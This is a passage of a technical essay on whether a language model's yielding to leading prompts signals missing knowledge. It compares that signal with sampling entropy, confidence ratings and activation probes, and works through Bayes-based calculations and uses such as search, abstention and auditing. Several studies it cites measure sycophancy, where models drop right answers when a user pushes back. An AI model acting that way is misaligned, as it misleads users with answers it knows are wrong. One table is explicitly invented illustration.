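The follow-up is asked in a new conversation because the planted premise could influence the answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach could not avoid this problem, and some of their participants may have answered "Moses" to the direct question because they had just read the name. Both yes-or-no versions are asked because "Is it true that…?" can itself be a leading prompt. GPT-4o was right 26 percentage points more often when the correct answer was yes than when it was no.

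The table shows invented results for a model that accepted all four planted premises.

| Question with a planted premise | Follow-up question | Ten answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? | Who took the animals onto the ark? | Noah 10 | The model overlooked something it knew |
| How deep is the Diamantina Trench, in the Pacific? | Which ocean is the Diamantina Trench in? | Indian 4, Pacific 3, Southern 3 | Consistent with missing knowledge |
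| Which school did Kang Ji-hwan, born in 1990, attend? | In what year was Kang Ji-hwan born? | Seven different years | Consistent with missing knowledge |
| When did Barack Obama leave Chicago, where he was born? | In which city was Barack Obama born? | Chicago 10 | The model already held the false belief |

Consistently correct replies show that the model had the knowledge when it accepted the premise, much as a witness who recalls a detail after a warning must have stored it. A single correct reply may be a guess. Wrong or changing replies are consistent with missing knowledge but don't prove it, because the model may have stored the fact and be unable to produce it in reply to that question.

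Without a leading prompt, the model gave the false answer to the question about Obama every time, so the planted premise did not mislead it. This does not count as yielding under the definition, although the model does lack the right answer.

The direct follow-up question is a neutral test of knowledge, and it works just as well without the planted premise. The premise mainly shows whether a model applies what it knows when nobody asks about it, which is useful to learn but different from whether the model has the knowledge.

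Suppose a model behaved like Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants on 100 questions with false premises. It would know the relevant fact for 73 questions but still accept the premise in about 38 of them. It would also accept the premise in about 16 of the 27 questions where it did not know the fact. A tester who asked direct follow-up questions about only the 54 accepted premises would find 16 of the 27 gaps. Asking direct questions about all 100 would also find the other 11.

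## Deciding whether the signal is good enough to use

Yielding is a useful signal if it changes the odds that the model lacks the answer by enough to justify acting on it. Whether it does depends on how often the model lacks the answers to the questions being asked and on how it responds to suggestions.

### What one yield is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a yield:

odds of unknown after a yield = odds before × (yield rate on unknown questions / yield rate on known questions)

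The MUSE experiments, which compared how often models switched answers with how much their sampled answers varied, supply most of what this calculation needs. Guo and colleagues report three switch rates for each model and subject: one for all questions, one for questions where the samples agreed ("certain"), and one for the rest ("uncertain"). The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, so the share of uncertain questions is

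share uncertain = (overall rate − rate when certain) / (rate when uncertain − rate when certain)

On economics, Llama 3.3 70B yielded on 9.9% of all questions, 7.0% of the certain ones and 77.2% of the uncertain ones. Uncertain questions therefore make up (9.9 − 7.0) / (77.2 − 7.0), or about 4.1%, of the total. Out of 1,000 such questions, 41 would be uncertain, and Llama would yield on 32 of those and 67 of the other 959. Only 32% of its yields would come from uncertain questions.

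The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5.4, again per 1,000 questions.

| Model and subject | Uncertain questions | Yields on uncertain | Yields on certain | Share of yields on uncertain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 41 | 32 | 67 | 32% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, economics | 98 | 21 | 50 | 30% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4, business | 406 | 121 | 83 | 59% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 333 | 60 | 111 | 35% | 1.1 |

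Llama's economics result had an AUROC of 0.85, but two-thirds of its yields came from questions it answered the same way every time, because those questions were much more common. A yield is still informative there, since it raises the chance that the question is uncertain from 4% to 32%. For GPT-5.4 on diagnosis, a yield provides almost no information, since it raises the chance only from 33% to 35%. The business figure of 59% is the highest in the table mainly because GPT-5.4 was uncertain about so many business questions.

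Rounding matters when the rates are close together. Guo and colleagues report them to a tenth of a percentage point, so Llama's share of uncertain questions could be between 4.0% and 4.3%, but GPT-5.4's share on diagnosis could be anywhere from 27% to 40%. The conclusion about diagnosis still holds, because switch rates of 16.6% and 18.1% are too close to separate the two groups, whatever their sizes. On business, Guo and colleagues write in the text that GPT-5.4 was uncertain on nearly 50% of questions, but the share calculated from the rates is 41%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. If the share were 50%, 68% of yields would be on uncertain questions.

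All of these figures use uncertainty as a stand-in for ignorance, so when the model yields on a question it always gets wrong, that counts as a false alarm. Some of the "certain" questions may also be less certain than they look. Huang and Zhang point out that after 21 matching answers, the probability of a different answer could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives about 6% for the 50 samples that Guo and colleagues took from GPT-5.4 and 3% for the 100 they took from the other models.

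### Gaps that produce no yield

The yield rate on questions a model doesn't know the answer to is also the share of its knowledge gaps that the test finds. GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 21.9% of the economics questions it was uncertain about, so the test would miss nearly four in five. Claude Opus 5 kept its moral verdicts even on stories where it was undecided. If it responds to factual questions in the same way, the test would find no gaps, however many questions were asked.

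A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can work around this problem. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, though only half of them did. But its log-odds for "yes" tended to be higher for the valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing the usual cut-off with one fitted to other questions raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The task was logic and the prompts did not suggest an answer, but even if a model always or never yields, leading prompts may shift its log-odds further on questions it does not know. If so, the tester can choose a cut-off that identifies those questions.

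Confident errors are harder to detect. Tan and colleagues collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples and tested several detectors besides semantic entropy on them. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that varied between samples | Errors that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
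| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The classifiers in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Every detector did worse on the repeated errors. Tan and colleagues did not try leading prompts, but the threshold argument implies that yielding should do about as badly as semantic entropy. A second model helps because different models rarely make the same mistakes.

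Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of confident error in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. As in the *HACK* experiments, they took questions that a model reliably got right and repeated them in a new setting, with either a student who only had to pass a test or a child who wanted help with a school project. The models now got some of the questions wrong. For each of three measures of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold.

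Many of the same errors appeared in both settings, so chance does not explain them well. For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made certainty a worse guide to correctness. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and after tuning about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

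A detector that measures certainty cannot distinguish the two kinds of error, but only one of them shows missing knowledge. The models that Tan and colleagues tested gave the wrong answer to a neutral question every time, so they did not know the right one, and a test based on yielding would probably miss the gap. The models in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* did know the answer, and a tester who saw only the wrong reply would report a gap that isn't there. Repeating the neutral question exposes this false alarm but not the repeated errors, which the tester can find only with the right answer or some other outside check.

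### Why each version needs new thresholds

Dang and colleagues' benchmark showed that training a model to resist suggestions can reduce yielding without adding much knowledge. A later method separates resistance from knowledge more cleanly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user said they preferred a wrong option. These answers included the model's mistakes, so it learned to stand by its answers whether or not it knew the facts, which removes the yields that a tester is looking for.

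The method made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the user's wrong option less often. Accuracy on neutral exam questions did not fall, and in the two largest Gemma models it rose slightly. The researchers say such training strengthens good behaviour a model already has and does not teach it anything new.

In one of their preliminary experiments, they ran Gemma 2 2B on questions that included a suggested answer and, without any training, replaced its activations with those from the neutral version of each question. The model then chose the suggested answer 14% of the time, down from 51%, though its parameters, and so whatever facts it had stored, had not changed.

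In the earlier example of the odds formula, a suggestion with a weight of 4 overturned the weak answer but not the known one. If training cut the suggestion's weight to 1.1, the suggestion would overturn neither, and a tester who kept the old prompt would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the weak answer. So the tester has to choose the strength of the suggestion again, using control questions on the newly trained model.

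Keeping a model from changing its answers can also prevent useful changes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded how many right answers they abandoned and how many wrong ones they corrected. Adding a fixed vector to the activations of Qwen3 4B cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. The model was then almost equally stable whether it was right or wrong, so a change of answer could reveal very little about whether it was right.

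The permitted length of the reply also affects the result. When Qwen3 4B was limited to 96 tokens in responding to the challenge, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Using a change of answer to predict an error therefore gives an AUROC of at least 0.52 with the shorter limit and 0.65 with the longer one. These are minimums because Lee did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to reply without any reasoning, but abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could reply in full. A tester should therefore keep the permitted reply length and the wording constant, and recalibrate if either changes.

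### What the alternatives cost

The main alternatives to a leading prompt differ in what they need as well as in price.

| Method | Replies per question | What else it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 2 | Control questions | Confident errors, and all gaps in a model that rarely yields |
| Repeated sampling | 5 to 15 | A way to group answers by meaning | Confident errors |
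| Self-rated confidence | 1 or 2 | Nothing, or token probabilities | Errors the model believes |
| Classifier on activations | 0 | The model's activations and labelled examples | Errors unlike those in its training set |
| One graded answer | 1 | The right answer | Lucky guesses |

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of using the signal. It tested five openly available models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, with eight answers to each question. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

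A single answer was nearly enough to identify the unknown facts. When one sampled answer was wrong, the label based on all eight answers was "unknown" in 91% to 97% of cases (the precision). Calling every fact unknown would have been right 71% to 88% of the time, so the gain was 8 to 20 points. The precision is slightly inflated because the single answer was also one of the eight used to set the label. A more important limitation is that someone has to know the right answer to see that the model's is wrong. The method can therefore label which facts a model knows using little compute, but it can't warn a user about a question nobody has checked.

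Aijaz and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations of three of the models, recorded before the model had written anything. These separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Once trained, the classifiers work without the right answer. But the comparison left out the weak facts and any unknown fact that the model got right even once. Those are the hardest facts to classify.

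Labelling every fact with eight samples took about 39 hours for Gemma 4 12B on a machine with eight H100 processors. Taking one sample first, and more only if that sample did not suggest the fact was unknown, would cut this to about seven hours. Using the classifier for the first pass would cut it to an estimated three hours. Distinguishing known facts from weak ones still took at least four samples.

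They also found that models from different families lack many of the same facts. When one model did not know a fact, another also did not know it 76% to 99% of the time. This was 4 to 22 points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing. A tester can therefore use an existing model's labels as a first draft for a new model, at least on obscure facts like these. This does not work for confident errors, which seldom overlapped between models in the work of Tan and colleagues.

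Self-rated confidence takes little compute to collect but, like other measures of uncertainty, it should be collected before the suggestion. Tran found that after one follow-up message, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence became better calibrated while its answer probabilities became less so. A classifier can also mislead after the first turn. Tran trained one to predict correctness from the activations behind Qwen's first answers, then left it unchanged. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the classifier's score for that answer rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score followed whichever answer the model kept, not whether the answer was correct.

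### Why figures from different datasets can't be ranked

The classifiers' 0.95 and the 0.85 for Llama's economics yields don't show which method is better, because the 0.95 measures how well a classifier separates obscure facts a model knows from those it never gets right, while the 0.85 measures how well yielding separates consistent answers from inconsistent ones.

The choice of questions alone can change which method ranks best. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2 7B on right and wrong answers supplied with several datasets. On three ordinary sets, asking the model whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the classifier still reached 0.93, but asking the model fell to 0.48. A researcher who used only TruthfulQA would conclude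 that classifiers are far better, even though the other sets show no clear difference.

Classifiers also depend on the data used to train them. When Cho and colleagues trained one on TruthfulQA alone and applied it to the three ordinary sets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger, instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the three small GPT-2 models. A published figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on new subject matter, unless the researchers tested it on subjects outside its training data.

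Precision carries over even less well to other sets of questions, because it depends on how many facts are unknown. In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, the largest gain raised precision from 71% to 91%, which multiplies the odds by about four. If only 10% of the questions were unknown, the same multiplier would give a precision of 31%. GPT-5.4's yields on economics questions also multiply the odds by about four, but they miss far more. GPT-5.4 yielded on only 22% of its uncertain questions, while the single graded answer caught about 99% of the unknown facts.

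A fair comparison runs every method on the same model, questions and knowledge labels, and gives each method the same number of replies. Wang and Stengel-Eskin came close to this when they tested DINCO, which compares a model's confidence in rival claims, against repeated sampling with a similar budget.

### Whether yielding adds anything to entropy

A method can work well alone and still be redundant when combined with others. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined everything they could observe from outside a model, including its text, token probabilities and how well its samples agreed. They then added a classifier on the activations and measured the change in AUROC.

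On a task where models had to recall security identifiers, the classifier alone scored 0.94 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline of outside information already scored 0.99 and 0.97, so the classifier added only 0.002 and 0.004. On multiple-choice questions it added 0.029 and 0.060. A weak baseline makes any new signal look more valuable than it is. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the full text of the model's replies.

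The same test for yielding would be

added value = AUROC(entropy and yielding) − AUROC(entropy alone)

with both scores predicting whether a question is unknown, on questions that played no part in fitting them. The knowledge labels have to come from graded answers, not from entropy. Entropy should also get as many extra samples as the leading prompts use up. MUSE's published rates can't answer the question, because Guo and colleagues deliberately did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

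The gain over entropy will probably be small. Yielding depends mainly on how far the model's preferred answer leads the alternatives, which entropy already reflects given enough samples. The rest depends mostly on how strongly the prompt pushes. Lee's results partly fit this. The model's confidence in its first answer predicted which right answers it would later abandon, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.80. Yet Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Confidence does not explain those changes, but missing knowledge probably doesn't either, so they would add noise.

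The gain could be larger when the tester can draw only a few samples, because the entropy estimate is then rough. Yielding could also help if two answers with the same probability rest on different amounts of evidence, as in the earlier coin example.

The most informative test uses questions on which every sample agrees, because entropy is zero for all of them and cannot rank them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions consistently, 80 right and 20 wrong. If it yields on eight of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, the yield rate is 10% in both groups and yielding adds no information. If it yields on eight of each, a yield raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 50%, which would be useful. Researchers who have MUSE-style data and an answer key could run this check without querying the models again.

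### Which uses can tolerate the errors

*Triggering a search.* A false alarm here costs a search, which is usually cheap, but a poor result can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Lee gives a break-even rule for challenges that works for searches too. If a search corrects a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share k of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the share of answers that were right beforehand is below

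c / (c + k)

Tran's experiments suggest that the benefit of searching depends heavily on whether the search finds the answer. On questions that models had twice answered wrongly, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors. A sentence that did not contain it corrected at most 16%, and turned up to 70% of right answers into wrong ones. Suppose sentences with the answer correct 70% of errors and spoil no right answers, while the others correct 10% of errors and spoil 70% of right answers. If half of the retrieved sentences contain the answer, c is 0.40, k is 0.35 and the break-even point is 53%. If nine in ten contain it, the break-even point rises to 90%.

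About two-thirds of Llama's yields in economics come from questions on which its answers agree. If the model is usually right on those questions, yielding would be a bad trigger for a search with the poorer search tool. With the better one, yielding would be a reasonable trigger, but the system might as well search for nearly every question.

More reasoning is a poor substitute for a search when a model does not know a fact. When Aijaz and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, it used about 20 times as many tokens, and the share of known facts in Arabic rose by 4.6 percentage points. For every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts led to a wrong answer.

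*Abstaining.* This use needs a much better signal, because false alarms withhold right answers and missed knowledge gaps reach the user as errors. If Llama abstained after every yield on 1,000 economics questions, it would withhold 99 answers, including 67 that it gives consistently. GPT-5.4 would withhold 171 answers on diagnosis, and 33% of the questions it still answered would be uncertain, the same share as without abstaining.

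The decision also requires a probability, which a yield alone does not provide. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should abstain whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. A yield can help estimate that chance, but only after the tester has measured yield rates on known and unknown questions from the same subject.

*Auditing.* An auditor who has the right answers should grade the model's neutral replies, since grading one answer per question already finds most gaps. Yielding is more useful when experts must check the answers by hand and can check only some of them. If they checked the economics questions on which Llama yielded, about one in three would be uncertain, compared with one in 24 if they chose at random. On diagnosis, choosing the questions on which GPT-5.4 yielded would save them almost no work. In either case, they should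 also check a random sample of the questions on which the model did not yield, because most confident errors are likely to be there.
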